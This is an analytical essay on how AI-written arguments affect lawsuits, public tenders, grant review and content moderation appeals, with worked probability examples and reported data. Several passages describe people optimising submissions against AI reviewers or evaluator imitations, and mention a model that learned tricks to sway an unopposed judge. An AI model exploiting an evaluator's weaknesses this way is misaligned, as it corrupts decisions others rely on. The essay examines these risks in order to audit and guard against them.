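AI could help every litigant who uses it and still lower the average success rate, because it also changes who goes to court. Suppose 1,000 people would sue without AI, and 200 of them (20%) would get a settlement or a judgment. With AI, 240 of them (24%) succeed. AI also persuades another 1,000 people with weaker cases to sue, and 100 of them (10%) succeed. In total, 340 of the 2,000 people succeed, so the average success rate falls from 20% to 17%.

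Plaintiffs now win 340 of 2,000 cases, so the overall success rate has fallen from 20% to 17%. Yet all the original plaintiffs now have a better chance, and 100 newcomers have won claims they would never otherwise have brought. The newcomers who lost may be worse off, since they spent time and money on their cases, and the people they sued had to pay for a defence.

The same problem affects the comparison between flagged and unflagged complaints. If people with weaker cases are more likely to file unedited AI text, those complaints will do worse even if AI improves each one. Conversely, if the people who used AI were mostly capable and had good cases, average results could improve even if its advice harmed them.

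Shah and Levy found little change in the mix of outcomes, which they take as a sign that the quality of cases hasn't changed much. That is plausible, but the mix could also have stayed the same because better briefs made up for weaker cases. To test which explanation is right, researchers would need to offer AI help at random to people who had already decided to sue or defend themselves, as trials of free legal representation have done with lawyers. Even then, opponents might respond by using more AI themselves.

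There is little other evidence on individual successes. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* notes that no database tracks how often self-represented litigants win with AI. Failures are easier to find. One database recorded 52 rulings in February 2026 that someone had used AI improperly, up from two in February 2025. This imbalance in the evidence probably makes AI advocacy look worse than it is, because judges often mention the invented cases they catch but may never know that AI wrote a sound brief.

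### Firms and frequent litigants

There is even less evidence on whether companies win more with AI. The rise in docket entries suggests that lawyers are writing more, and Shah and Levy think AI may be part of the reason. But filing more motions doesn't show that a company won more cases or paid smaller settlements. AI use is also harder to detect when lawyers edit the drafts before filing them, as a company's lawyers are likely to do, and the company may keep its settlement terms confidential. The most concrete figure on a repeat player's gain from software still comes from before generative AI, when Allstate's payouts on claims valued with Colossus fell by roughly 20%.

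Such gains may appear first in debt collection. Georgetown Law refers to studies of state courts in which corporate filers used AI to sue debtors, and notes that many of these companies aim to win by default, so they could profit from AI without persuading anyone. Suppose a company holds 10,000 unpaid debts of $400 each and would collect half of them by suing. If each case cost $250, the company would lose an average of $50 per case, so it wouldn't sue. If AI reduced the cost to $150, it would gain an average of $50 per case, or $500,000 in total.

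A better AI judge would do little to protect the debtors who never answered, because it would have only the company's arguments to evaluate. A chatbot that helped them file an answer on time might do more. The company's win rate is also a poor measure of its gain. If cheaper lawsuits led it to pursue weaker claims, it could win a smaller share of its cases and still make more money.

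## Procurement and grants, where many applicants face one scorer

Companies that bid for public contracts and scientists who apply for grants can benefit from AI the way debt collectors can, by filing more. Unlike the parties to a lawsuit, however, applicants don't answer one another. If a rival exaggerates its experience in a bid to rewire a school, the electrical subcontractor will probably never see the claim or have a chance to dispute it. The evaluator scores every submission and sets a cutoff, and an applicant just below it usually gets nothing.

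### A contest with a cut-off

Suppose a funder pays for the 10% of applications with the highest scores. Each score is the application's true quality plus noise from sources such as a tired reviewer or a lucky choice of panel. Quality and noise each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the average score, at a score of 1.81.

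An applicant picked at random wins 10% of the time. If AI improves the presentation of that one application without improving the project, and this adds 0.5 to its score, its chance of winning rises to about 18%. The gain depends on how good the project is.

| True quality of the project | Chance of winning | Chance with a presentation gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 21% | 38% |
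| 2 standard deviations above average | 57% | 75% |

Other applicants can buy the same help. If half of them do, the cut-off rises to about 2.09, and those with AI win 13% of the time while those without it win 7%. If everyone does, the cut-off rises by the full 0.5 and everyone's chance returns to 10%. Applicants have then paid for the AI and none has gained, but anyone who stopped paying would have only a 5% chance.

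The funder might hardly notice a difference when only some applicants use AI. The winning projects are on average 1.24 standard deviations better than the average application when nobody uses AI, and 1.22 when half the applicants do, provided that good and bad applicants are equally likely to use it. Unequal presentation mostly changes which of the good applicants win, so it harms fairness more than the quality of the research.

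Applicants can also apply more often. If each application has a 10% chance of success, three independent applications give a 27% chance of at least one award (1 − 0.9³), which is higher than the chance better presentation gives a single application. If the same team writes all three and they are equally good, the chance is about 22%, because a weak team submits three weak applications.

If everyone triples their applications and the number of awards stays the same, each applicant's chance is again about 10%, but the reviewers have three times as much to read. The extra reading could do more damage than polished applications do. If hurried reading doubled the noise in the reviewers' scores, the average quality of the winners would fall from 1.24 to 0.78.

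### Ten bids become five hundred

Some US officials think AI has already sharply increased the number of responses agencies receive. At a conference in October 2026, Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Department of Transportation, said that agencies used to get perhaps 10 responses when they asked companies for information or proposals. They now get 500, he said, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us." Wilkinson (2026) reports the remark in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*. The figures are one official's impression, not a count, and they include responses to requests for information, which agencies use for market research before they buy anything.

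A fall in the cost of bidding could produce a rise of that size. Suppose a contract would bring the winner a profit of $100,000, and many firms could carry it out equally well. Firms keep entering as long as their chance of winning is worth more than the cost of a bid, so ten enter if a bid costs $10,000, and 500 enter if AI cuts that cost to $200.

The firms spend a total of $100,000 in both cases, so cheaper bids don't make the average bidder better off. Cheaper bids do let in firms that couldn't have risked $10,000, possibly including the subcontractor with six employees. The buyer may get a better choice, but it also has 50 times as many bids to read.

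Presentation also matters relatively more when more applicants compete, or when a funder supports only one proposal in a hundred. With one award among 500 bids, a gain of 0.5 nearly triples a random applicant's chance of winning, from 0.2% to 0.58%.

In *PPN 017* (2025), a guidance note on AI in procurement first issued in 2023, the British government told its departments to prepare for more bids. It allows suppliers to write bids with AI and compares the risks to those of hiring a bid writer. The comparison suggests that small firms might gain, since many of them could not afford bid writers and large contractors already could.

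Departments can ask suppliers whether they used AI, but the answers to the note's sample questions shouldn't affect the score. The note recommends allowing more time for procurement and, where proportionate, adding checks such as site visits, clarification questions and supplier presentations.

Lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer expect AI to lead some suppliers to bid more often, without a matching increase in the capacity to evaluate bids. They also warn that bidders who give a chatbot the same invitation to tender may get nearly identical answers. The buyer could then learn little from the written answers about who could do the work, and the award would depend more on price, past contracts or luck.

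In a request for information that Wilkinson quotes, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement told vendors that AI had made it easier to produce "highly polished, technically accurate written proposals" and asked how it could distinguish real ability from generated text.

A buyer that gives more weight to past contracts helps firms that have already won some. A new firm may be just as capable as one that has rewired thirty schools, but it has no past work to show. A practical test, such as a small sample of the work, gives the new firm a fairer chance. But a sample costs more to prepare than a page of text, so requiring one could bring back some of the expense that AI removed.

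### Which public buyers use AI on bids

Public buyers have mostly announced AI that helps human evaluators, as in the pilot in the US state of Georgia in early 2025. A US Defense Department request for proposals in 2026 warned bidders that the government might use AI to summarise proposals, check that they met the requirements, and identify strengths, weaknesses and risks. Wilkinson reports that the department reserved all final judgments for its own staff. The department wanted the option of using AI, but the warning is not evidence that it did so.

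These supporting tasks can still affect the result. A person who has 500 proposals to evaluate may rely heavily on the summaries. Michael Brewer, a lawyer whom Wilkinson quotes, thinks AI could easily invent or misdescribe details that matter to the award. Unlike parties in the American Arbitration Association's service, who can correct the summaries of their submissions, a bidder that doesn't see the summary has no chance to correct it and may never learn that it left out the bidder's best qualification.

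Australia's Digital Transformation Agency announced in October 2025 that it would explore AI support for evaluation panels, especially in rounds with many applications. Pollock (2025) reports in *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* that the agency had spent 18 months on research and testing and found that AI could streamline the work. The agency said the AI would assist human evaluators, not replace them.

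NOE CPC's *The Moderation Assistant* describes software for procurement staff in Britain's National Health Service that checks the feedback evaluators write for suppliers and points out ambiguous or subjective wording. The software doesn't evaluate bids or recommend scores. Clearer feedback could help a first-time bidder understand why it lost, but it helps a frequent bidder more. A company that bids fifty times a year can give fifty sets of comments to the model that writes its next bid.

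AI seems to be used more before a public tender than during it. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites an OECD mapping of AI models in public procurement, which found that 54% supported planning and other work before the tender and 31% supported the tender itself. Brazil's federal auditors, for example, built a system called Alice to detect fraud and manage risk.

Few binding rules cover the use of AI in evaluation. As of October 2026, no US federal acquisition rule governed how agencies could use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The British note covers suppliers' use of AI in detail, but its main advice to evaluators is the general principle that AI should support decisions and officials shouldn't rely on it.

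Brojka writes that a procurement system might escape the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI if it only does preparatory work that a person later reviews. The uses the Defense Department listed would probably fit that description. A buyer could therefore have AI summarise 500 bids and avoid those rules, even if the officials who reviewed the summaries rarely opened the bids.

### Albania's AI minister

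In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI bot called Diella as a member of his cabinet. The Express Tribune's *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders.

There is no sign that it has done so. Brojka concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was closer to public relations than procurement policy. She understood that the government's information technology agency would buy a different AI system for tenders. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to permit AI, but the uses she lists don't include scoring bids. They are drafting requests for proposals, supporting electronic auctions and purchasing systems, handling complaints, and monitoring contracts.

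Rama later said that Albania was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. In his speech, which the government's Media and Information Agency published in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that Diella would oversee the examination and evaluation of bids but was still "being prepared" for this work. According to the agency's summary, humans will continue to make the decisions.

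Officials have given unclear dates for introducing AI in procurement. Economy Minister Delina Ibrahimaj wanted it by autumn of the following year, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In the October 2026 headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, she says its use would begin "within autumn".

The part of the plan most likely to help small firms is a cut in paperwork, which has little to do with argument. Rama said that Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that companies would no longer have to collect documents for every bid. A large contractor can pay staff to collect them, but the owner of a small firm may lose days of work. By Rama's figures, small and medium-sized firms already win 93% of Albania's public contracts, compared with 46% in the European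 Union, though he acknowledged that the two economies differ. The benefit may therefore be less paperwork for firms that already win contracts.

Albania wanted to reduce corruption, which lets money influence a decision regardless of the bid's quality. An AI evaluator can't take a bribe, but the officials who write the technical requirements or control the system still can. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Brojka also warns that a model trained on past tenders would learn to prefer the firms that corruption had favoured. Those firms could keep their advantage without paying more bribes, and the decisions would look more neutral than before.

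### AI-assisted proposals at two US agencies

Researchers have better data on grants than on procurement, though confidentiality limits the data on both. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, looked for signs of AI writing in 221,425 abstracts of funded applications from three American and British funders. Such data can show how common AI writing is among winners, but not whether it helped them win, because they exclude rejected applications.

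*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers unfunded proposals as well as funded ones. It is the source of the four-point advantage at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mentioned earlier. Two large research universities gave the researchers every proposal they had submitted from 2021 to 2025, about 4,100 to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of science.

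To estimate how much of an abstract AI had written or changed, the researchers had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT. They used the differences in word frequency between the two versions to identify statistical patterns of AI text. From 2023 on, abstracts fell into two groups. One had almost no sign of AI, and in the other the estimated share of AI-modified sentences clustered around 10–15%.

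The researchers then compared each scientist's proposals with others by the same scientist, which removes any lasting difference in talent or reputation. Moving from low AI involvement (the 25th percentile) to high involvement (the 75th) was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the chance of NIH funding. They found no statistically significant relationship at NSF.

In the example with the cut-off, a rise from 10% to 14% would take a presentation gain of about 0.28, a little more than half of the 0.5 assumed there. But some of the four-point rise may not come from presentation, because scientists may use AI more for safe, routine projects that NIH would have funded anyway. For this reason, Qian and colleagues say their results are correlations and don't show that AI caused the success.

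The AI-assisted proposals were also closer in meaning to projects that the same agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, high AI involvement was associated with distinctiveness about five percentile points lower at NSF and four at NIH. To check whether AI wording alone could explain this, the researchers measured the 2021 abstracts before and after the rewriting. The rewritten versions were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, so the later proposals probably contained more conventional ideas, not just more conventional wording.

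The advantage is harder to attribute to clear writing because abstracts with more AI involvement were harder to read by a standard measure. Reviewers at NIH may have liked the familiar ideas, the professional tone or something else. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may reward safe projects that lead to several papers, but they didn't test this.

Funded NIH projects with high AI involvement produced about 5% more publications in their first year or two, but not significantly more highly cited ones. One might expect fewer papers if AI had merely helped weak projects get past the reviewers. However, the number of papers is a crude measure of merit, and AI may also have helped the same scientists write those papers.

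### Six applications a year

Because of the volume of applications, NIH has accepted at most six per calendar year from each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) since the 25 September 2025 deadline. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*.

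NIH wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it acted because it had seen investigators submit large numbers of applications, some possibly generated with AI, and feared this would unfairly strain review. Few applications came from people who averaged more than six a year, but the notice mentions evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications.

If each application had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who filed 40 could expect four awards on average and would almost certainly get at least one. Someone who filed six would average 0.6 awards and have a 47% chance of at least one. The six-application limit therefore removes most of the advantage of filing in volume, though an investigator who files six still has a large lead over one who has time for a single application.

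A limit of six applications doesn't stop anyone from using AI to prepare 40 drafts and submitting the best six. This is best-of-n sampling with whole projects, and it means applicants compete on how well they choose among drafts instead of how many they submit. An experienced grant office that knows what reviewers like would choose better than a newcomer. But reviewers would have 34 fewer applications to read, and the six they received might contain better ideas.

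The limit also applies per investigator rather than per institution. A university with 500 investigators could submit up to 3,000 applications a year, while a small college with five could submit 30. This may be reasonable, because the university has more scientists who need money, but it means the limit does more to protect reviewers than to equalise institutions.

NIH also introduced a rule at the same time that it won't regard an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. Qian and colleagues note that NSF takes a milder approach, holding investigators responsible for accuracy and originality and encouraging them to disclose AI use.

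Under the NIH rule, it is hard to separate developing an idea from editing the text. A chemist might design a study, write it up in Korean and ask a chatbot for an English version. AI would have produced every English sentence, though the idea would be entirely the chemist's. If a funder used AI-text detectors to find violations, the chemist could be more likely to be flagged than a native English speaker who took the idea from a chatbot and then rewrote the proposal by hand.

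### When AI reads the applications

The four-point advantage at NIH comes from a system built on human peer review. An AI reviewer could respond to polish more strongly or less. The tests described earlier give reasons to expect a problem, but they took place outside real funding rounds.

Hwang and colleagues found that irrelevant cues swayed AI graders, and Khan and colleagues found that evaluators did worse as a lone adviser became more persuasive. A grant applicant is like that lone adviser, because no opponent will point out thin preliminary data.

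Applicants could also practise on an AI reviewer. Someone who rewrote a proposal a hundred times to get a higher score from a copy of the funder's model might unintentionally find tricks like those that Kenton and colleagues' unopposed model learned.

The agreement with human reviewers that Thelwall measured for the Swedish fellowships wouldn't rule this out. If better scientists also tended to write better in past applications, a model that scored only the writing would still agree with the experts fairly often. Once everyone used AI to write, writing quality would be a poor guide to the quality of the scientist.

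A funder could test this more directly by polishing old proposals, much as Qian and colleagues rewrote old abstracts for another purpose, and having the AI reviewer score both versions. If an expert confirmed that the rewriting added no new points, any increase in score would measure the reward for presentation.

A more consistent reviewer could have mixed effects. If AI halved the noise in the example, the average quality of the winners would rise from 1.24 to 1.57. But a presentation gain of 0.5 would then raise a random applicant's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, rather than to 18%, because luck would affect scores less. Consistency would also reduce the benefit of repeatedly submitting similar projects in the hope of a generous reviewer.

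AI screening before peer review, as in the "la Caixa" Foundation's pilot, affects a different group of applicants. Suppose a screen rejects the lowest 20% of applications, and one applicant's weak English lowers their score by 0.5. Their chance of getting through falls from 80% to 69%. If a chatbot removes the penalty, their chance returns to 80%. For someone who already writes well, a gain of 0.5 raises the chance only from 80% to 88%.

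### Newcomers, second languages and grant offices

Applicants who write in a second language may have the most to gain from cheap AI. In the 10% contest, a language penalty of 0.5 cuts a random applicant's chance to 5%, so removing it doubles that chance. Removing it also improves the decision, because the penalty is unrelated to the project. A much more expensive model would add little once the English was good.

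It is unknown whether this has happened at NIH or NSF. Qian and colleagues compared each scientist with themselves, so their main results don't show which kinds of scientist gained most. Their unfunded proposals also came from two large research universities. A scientist at a small college might gain more than four points, because nobody there had previously helped with proposals, or might gain less, because reviewers also care about laboratories and preliminary results.

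AI probably takes away some of what made experienced grant offices valuable. An office can tell a newcomer how to structure a proposal and what kinds of projects an agency tends to fund. A chatbot has learned much of this from public records, which may be one reason AI-assisted proposals look more like recently funded work. But the office still has its private files, including rejected proposals and the reviewers' comments on them, and can use them with the same chatbot.

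If the chatbot steers a newcomer's unusual proposal towards what the agency funded last year, the newcomer may be more likely to get a grant but end up with a different project. This risk is easy to miss because the higher success rate would look like a gain.

In procurement, small firms probably gain from AI mainly because they can afford to bid at all. Large contractors have more old bids, scores and descriptions of completed projects to reuse, and AI makes this material easier to search. If that raised the win rate from 10% to 12%, a company that bids on fifty contracts a year would win one more each year on average. With the same improvement, a small firm that bids twice a year would win one more every 25 years.

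## Content moderation appeals, where only one side argues

A polished grant proposal can hurt competing applicants, but a user who persuades a platform to restore a post may hurt someone who doesn't know about the appeal. Suppose a man posts a video mocking his neighbour's stammer, and the platform removes it for bullying. He appeals, saying that they are old friends who tease each other all the time. The neighbour could reply that they have never been friends and that this is his fourth such video in a month, but nobody asks her, so the reviewer has only his account.

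### The path of an appeal

A platform may find a post itself or receive a report about it from another user. The author can appeal if the platform removes the post, and the person who reported it can appeal if the platform leaves it up. The platform then reviews its own decision, and a user who is still dissatisfied may be able to go to an outside body or a court.

Who is absent depends on who appeals. When the man asks for his video back, the neighbour isn't there to respond. If the platform had left the video up and she had complained, the man probably wouldn't have been there to respond, though he might have had a good answer.

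Sometimes a post harms too many people for them all to take part in an appeal. Meta's Oversight Board reviews selected appeals about Facebook, Instagram and Threads and issues binding rulings, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees, none of whom could have answered for everyone it attacked.

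### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two ways to challenge a platform's decision, one of which is a complaint to the platform itself under Article 20. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must give reasons for its answer, and it must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds, such as information showing that the post didn't break the rules. The duty to reverse therefore depends partly on what the user writes, which gives a well-argued complaint some legal force.

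Article 20 also requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This may be weaker than a right to a human reviewer. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording seems to let people supervise the system at a high level without examining every complaint. On that reading, an AI model could decide the neighbour's case while a member of staff checked a sample of its decisions.

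Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body of their choice. The body must be independent of both platforms and users, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a page by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The body's decisions don't bind the platform. Under Prighter's text of the article, both sides must engage in good faith, and the user can still go to court.

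Users pay nothing or a nominal fee for out-of-court dispute settlement, and those who lose don't have to cover the platform's costs, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a page by the Czech regulator CTU. The settlement body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases. With so little money at risk, the main burden on users is the time it takes to prepare a dispute, which AI can reduce.

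### Appeals with nowhere to argue

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Until recently, then, a stronger model may not have helped users appeal on either platform, because they couldn't submit the arguments it wrote.

That is about to change in the EU. The European Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 30 November 2026). People who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

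Someone could then attach a document proving that they own a Facebook page, which would be new and relevant. The man with the video could also write three moving paragraphs about his long friendship with his neighbour, and the reviewer could not easily check them.

### Who reads the appeal

How much those paragraphs help him depends on whether a person or an AI reads them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says AI will lead enforcement wherever it has consistently beaten the company's existing systems in tests. People will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta doesn't promise the same for appeals about single posts, and in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* it expects less human review in areas that AI can easily handle.

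Journalists describe a more automated process. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, writes that Meta has apparently automated much of its complaint handling, and doubts that a text box and an attachment are enough to reverse a wrongful ban. Both reports could be consistent with Meta's account if AI rejects most appeals before a person sees them, or if the person usually approves the AI's decision.

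Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored tracks online censorship, told Ströbele Romero that Meta should explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. The answer matters because, as Suttle and Lillis found, some AI models rarely give way to a one-sided argument and others nearly always do.

Meta reports that its AI systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. But these figures cover detection, before any user has argued against the system's decision.

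### What the reversal figures measure

The most detailed recent figures on reversals come from Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body certified under Article 21. Users fill in a short form, and the centre asks the platform for the disputed post. The centre's staff then check whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour without a review.

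The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made about 10,300 decisions. The table's figure for default decisions on suspended accounts is estimated from the centre's other totals.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
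|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| Removed post | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Post left up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of decisions if default decisions count, but only 59% of those in which someone looked at the post. The Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) said that more than three-quarters of the centre's decisions had gone against the platforms. That figure is comparable with the later 59% only if both treated default decisions the same way.

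Even the 59% isn't the platforms' error rate, because people dispute the decisions they think are wrong, and platforms sent the content in only some of those cases. The Oversight Board also chooses which cases it hears, so its reversals are an even poorer guide to how often Meta makes mistakes.

The centre overturned most decisions, whether that meant restoring a removed post or recommending that one be taken down. This could mean that platforms make many mistakes of both kinds, but a reviewer who sympathised with whoever complained would produce the same pattern. The variation between topics is some evidence that sympathy alone doesn't explain the results. When users wanted a post taken down, they won 75% of disputes about violence and crime, but only 37% about harassment and 31% about misinformation.

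Winning a dispute before an outside reviewer often changes nothing. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by three organisations that campaign against hate speech, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Persuading the outside reviewer is therefore worth much less than persuading the platform.

These figures also say little about AI reviewers, because the centre attributes its decisions to an expert team.

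### Whether the wording matters

The best evidence on wording comes from a Reddit community for sharing pictures, where volunteer moderators handle appeals from people they have banned. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) collected the first messages from 6,543 past appeals, 12.9% of which had succeeded. A simple program using only single words and pairs of words could predict fairly accurately which appeals the moderators had granted.

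The wording of the appeals may not have changed the decisions. Someone banned over a misunderstanding probably writes more politely than someone banned for racist abuse, and the moderators also looked at users' past behaviour. But moderators said in interviews that they were more likely to forgive people who apologised or took the trouble to explain themselves. One had asked users to write at least 200 words as a sign of good faith.

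The researchers then ran an experiment with 880 people who appealed between April and August 2022. They randomly assigned about half to fill in a form explaining their behaviour and describing the rule they had broken before a moderator would see their appeal. Only 30% finished it, and most people who had sent abusive messages gave up. Moderators granted 42 of the 442 appeals in this group and 48 of the 438 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

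Asking for fuller explanations didn't lead to more successful appeals. But the form may have helped some people make their case while discouraging others who would have won, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also tested only the effect of requiring an explanation and didn't compare better-written explanations with worse ones.

The experiment ended three months before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers used open-ended questions partly because regret is harder to fake in free text than with a checkbox. A chatbot can now produce 200 remorseful words in seconds, which would make effort a much weaker sign of sincerity. One moderator had already worried that people would work out how an automated system decided and give it a "planned response".

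No published study seems to have measured how many moderation appeals people write with AI, or whether those appeals succeed more often. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. But it had begun accepting disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts between those months, and organised groups sent many of the March cases.

The closest sign of an AI effect comes from outside content moderation, in complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman handled 54% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help, according to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026). If chatbots do the same for moderation, their first effect may be to tell people that they can appeal.

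### Who would gain from a persuadable reviewer

We therefore mostly have to infer who would gain. Ordinary users who have never appealed could gain a lot from a cheap model, especially if they don't know the rules. Facebook removed a nude picture by a photographer in Czechia even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the decision, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. A chatbot could have found the rule and quoted it in the first appeal. People who write poorly in the platform's main language could benefit too. Atreja and colleagues thought such users might have been more likely to abandon their form.

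Professional creators have more to gain from refining their appeals. Suppose a creator appeals 40 video removals a year, and each restored video earns $200. Raising the success rate from 30% to 40% would restore four more videos, worth $800. An agency with 100 such clients would gain $80,000 a year, enough to pay for a careful study of what works. It would also handle 4,000 appeals a year, so in less than two years it would have as many examples as Atreja and colleagues used to train their program.

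Organised groups can pool cases in the same way. The Digital Services Act, published by the Council of the European Union, states in an explanatory passage that users should be able to have an organisation complain on their behalf. This could give ordinary users some of the agency's advantages.

So far, the groups' advantage seems to come more from volume than from persuasion. The three organisations that campaign against hate speech won 68% of the disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the post, slightly below the 70% that users won across all reviewed disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up. But the organisations got decisions on more than 1,000 posts, and few individuals would have time to dispute that many.

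A persuadable reviewer would also help groups with worse motives. A political movement could have AI write hundreds of plausible complaints about its critics' posts. The critics might never get to answer, because Appeals Centre Europe's description of its procedure includes no step for hearing from the author of a post that someone else wants removed.

### Telling correction from persuasion

A high reversal rate can't show whether a reviewer is correcting mistakes or giving in to good arguments. Suppose reviewers at two platforms each receive 100 appeals against removals and restore 59 posts. At the first platform, 60 of the 100 removals were mistakes, and the reviewer restores 54 of those posts and five that should have stayed down. At the second, only 20 were mistakes, and the reviewer restores 19 of those posts and 40 that should have stayed down. The users who appealed are equally happy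 in both cases, but the second reviewer has wrongly restored eight times as many posts.

An audit could tell the two apart by starting with posts whose right answer is known. A panel would hear from both the author and the people affected, then decide whether each removal was correct. The auditor would give the reviewer the same posts several times, with different appeals:

- no explanation
- a plain explanation
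- the same points rewritten by a strong model
- an explanation with new, true evidence
- an explanation with a false but plausible claim, such as the man's story about his friendship

If the rewritten version led the reviewer to restore more posts that should have stayed down, presentation would be swaying it. If true evidence mainly helped posts that the platform had removed by mistake, the appeals would be working as intended. The false claim would test a separate weakness, because even a reviewer unmoved by style may need to ask the neighbour whether the claim is true.

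The auditor would need almost 700 correctly removed posts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful restorations from 10% to 15%. This assumes it uses different posts for each version, and it would probably need fewer if it reused them. That is a small number for a large platform, but getting the neighbour's side of 700 stories would take considerable work.

The Oversight Board may be well placed to ask for such a test. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new moderation system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it also invited the public to suggest ways to audit such systems and make appeals more transparent.

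## Whether equalising advocacy would remove the advantage

An audit could show whether a moderation reviewer is swayed by good writing, but it wouldn't give the neighbour anyone to argue for her. Equalised advocacy gives the parties similar means of argument without changing the reviewer.

If the briefs are equally good, d is zero in the formula given earlier, so k, the evaluator's sensitivity to argument, has no effect. The contractor then has a 40% chance of winning, whichever evaluator decides.

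However, a tribunal can't set d to zero directly. It can only equalise what goes into an argument, such as models, money or pages. Suppose the contractor's advocate would win 70% of balanced cases, so that k·d is 0.85. Suppose also that 0.30 of this comes from spending more on compute and 0.55 from well-ordered files, experience of past disputes and lawyers who know which emails matter. Equal compute budgets would remove only the 0.30. The contractor's chance of winning would fall from 61% to about 54%, still well above the 40% it would be if d were zero.

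Equal budgets can even hurt the weaker side. Suppose each party may spend $100 on compute. The contractor has already sorted its correspondence, so it spends the whole $100 on its argument, which is all it had planned to spend. The subcontractor's owner has four years of unsorted email and spends $80 finding the relevant messages, which leaves $20 for the argument.

### The same model for both sides

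A tribunal could require both parties to write with the same model. Neither could then gain by buying a stronger model, and model strength made a large difference in Suttle and Lillis's trials. The parties could still differ in research, rehearsal and the number of drafts. A party could also evade the rule by writing its brief with a better model and having the required model reproduce it with small changes.

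Even if both parties obeyed, the briefs might not be equally good. Carro and colleagues found that models are more persuasive when they defend positions they already favour. A shared model that tended to read notice clauses strictly would probably write a better brief for the contractor.

If both sides use the same model, they may also make the same mistakes. Suppose the contractor's model misreads the contract in 10% of cases. If the subcontractor uses a different model that misses one in ten of those errors, the mistake reaches the evaluator unchallenged in 1% of cases. If the subcontractor uses a copy that makes the same mistake every time, it reaches the evaluator unchallenged in 10% of cases.

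Parties using different models can still be evenly matched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally persuasive in Suttle and Lillis's trials. A tribunal could let each party choose from a list of models with similar win rates, but it would have to retest them whenever it changed the evaluator.

### Metering compute

A limit on compute or spending is meant to curb extra drafts and long reasoning as well as the use of stronger models, but a fair unit is hard to choose. At the prices Vals AI reported, $10 wouldn't pay for one attempt at a legal task with Gemini 4 Argon, but it would pay for 83 attempts with Muse Ember, which passed almost as many tasks. A limit in tokens would favour the party whose model did more with each token.

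Work done outside the proceeding is even harder to count. Suppose a tribunal makes both parties write on its own computers and logs the compute they use. A landlord could still spend $50,000 rehearsing against an imitation of the evaluator, condense the lessons into a page of instructions, and paste that page into the tribunal's system at the start of every dispute. The log would record only a few cents of compute. Reedi and colleagues' evolved strategies were short texts like these instructions.

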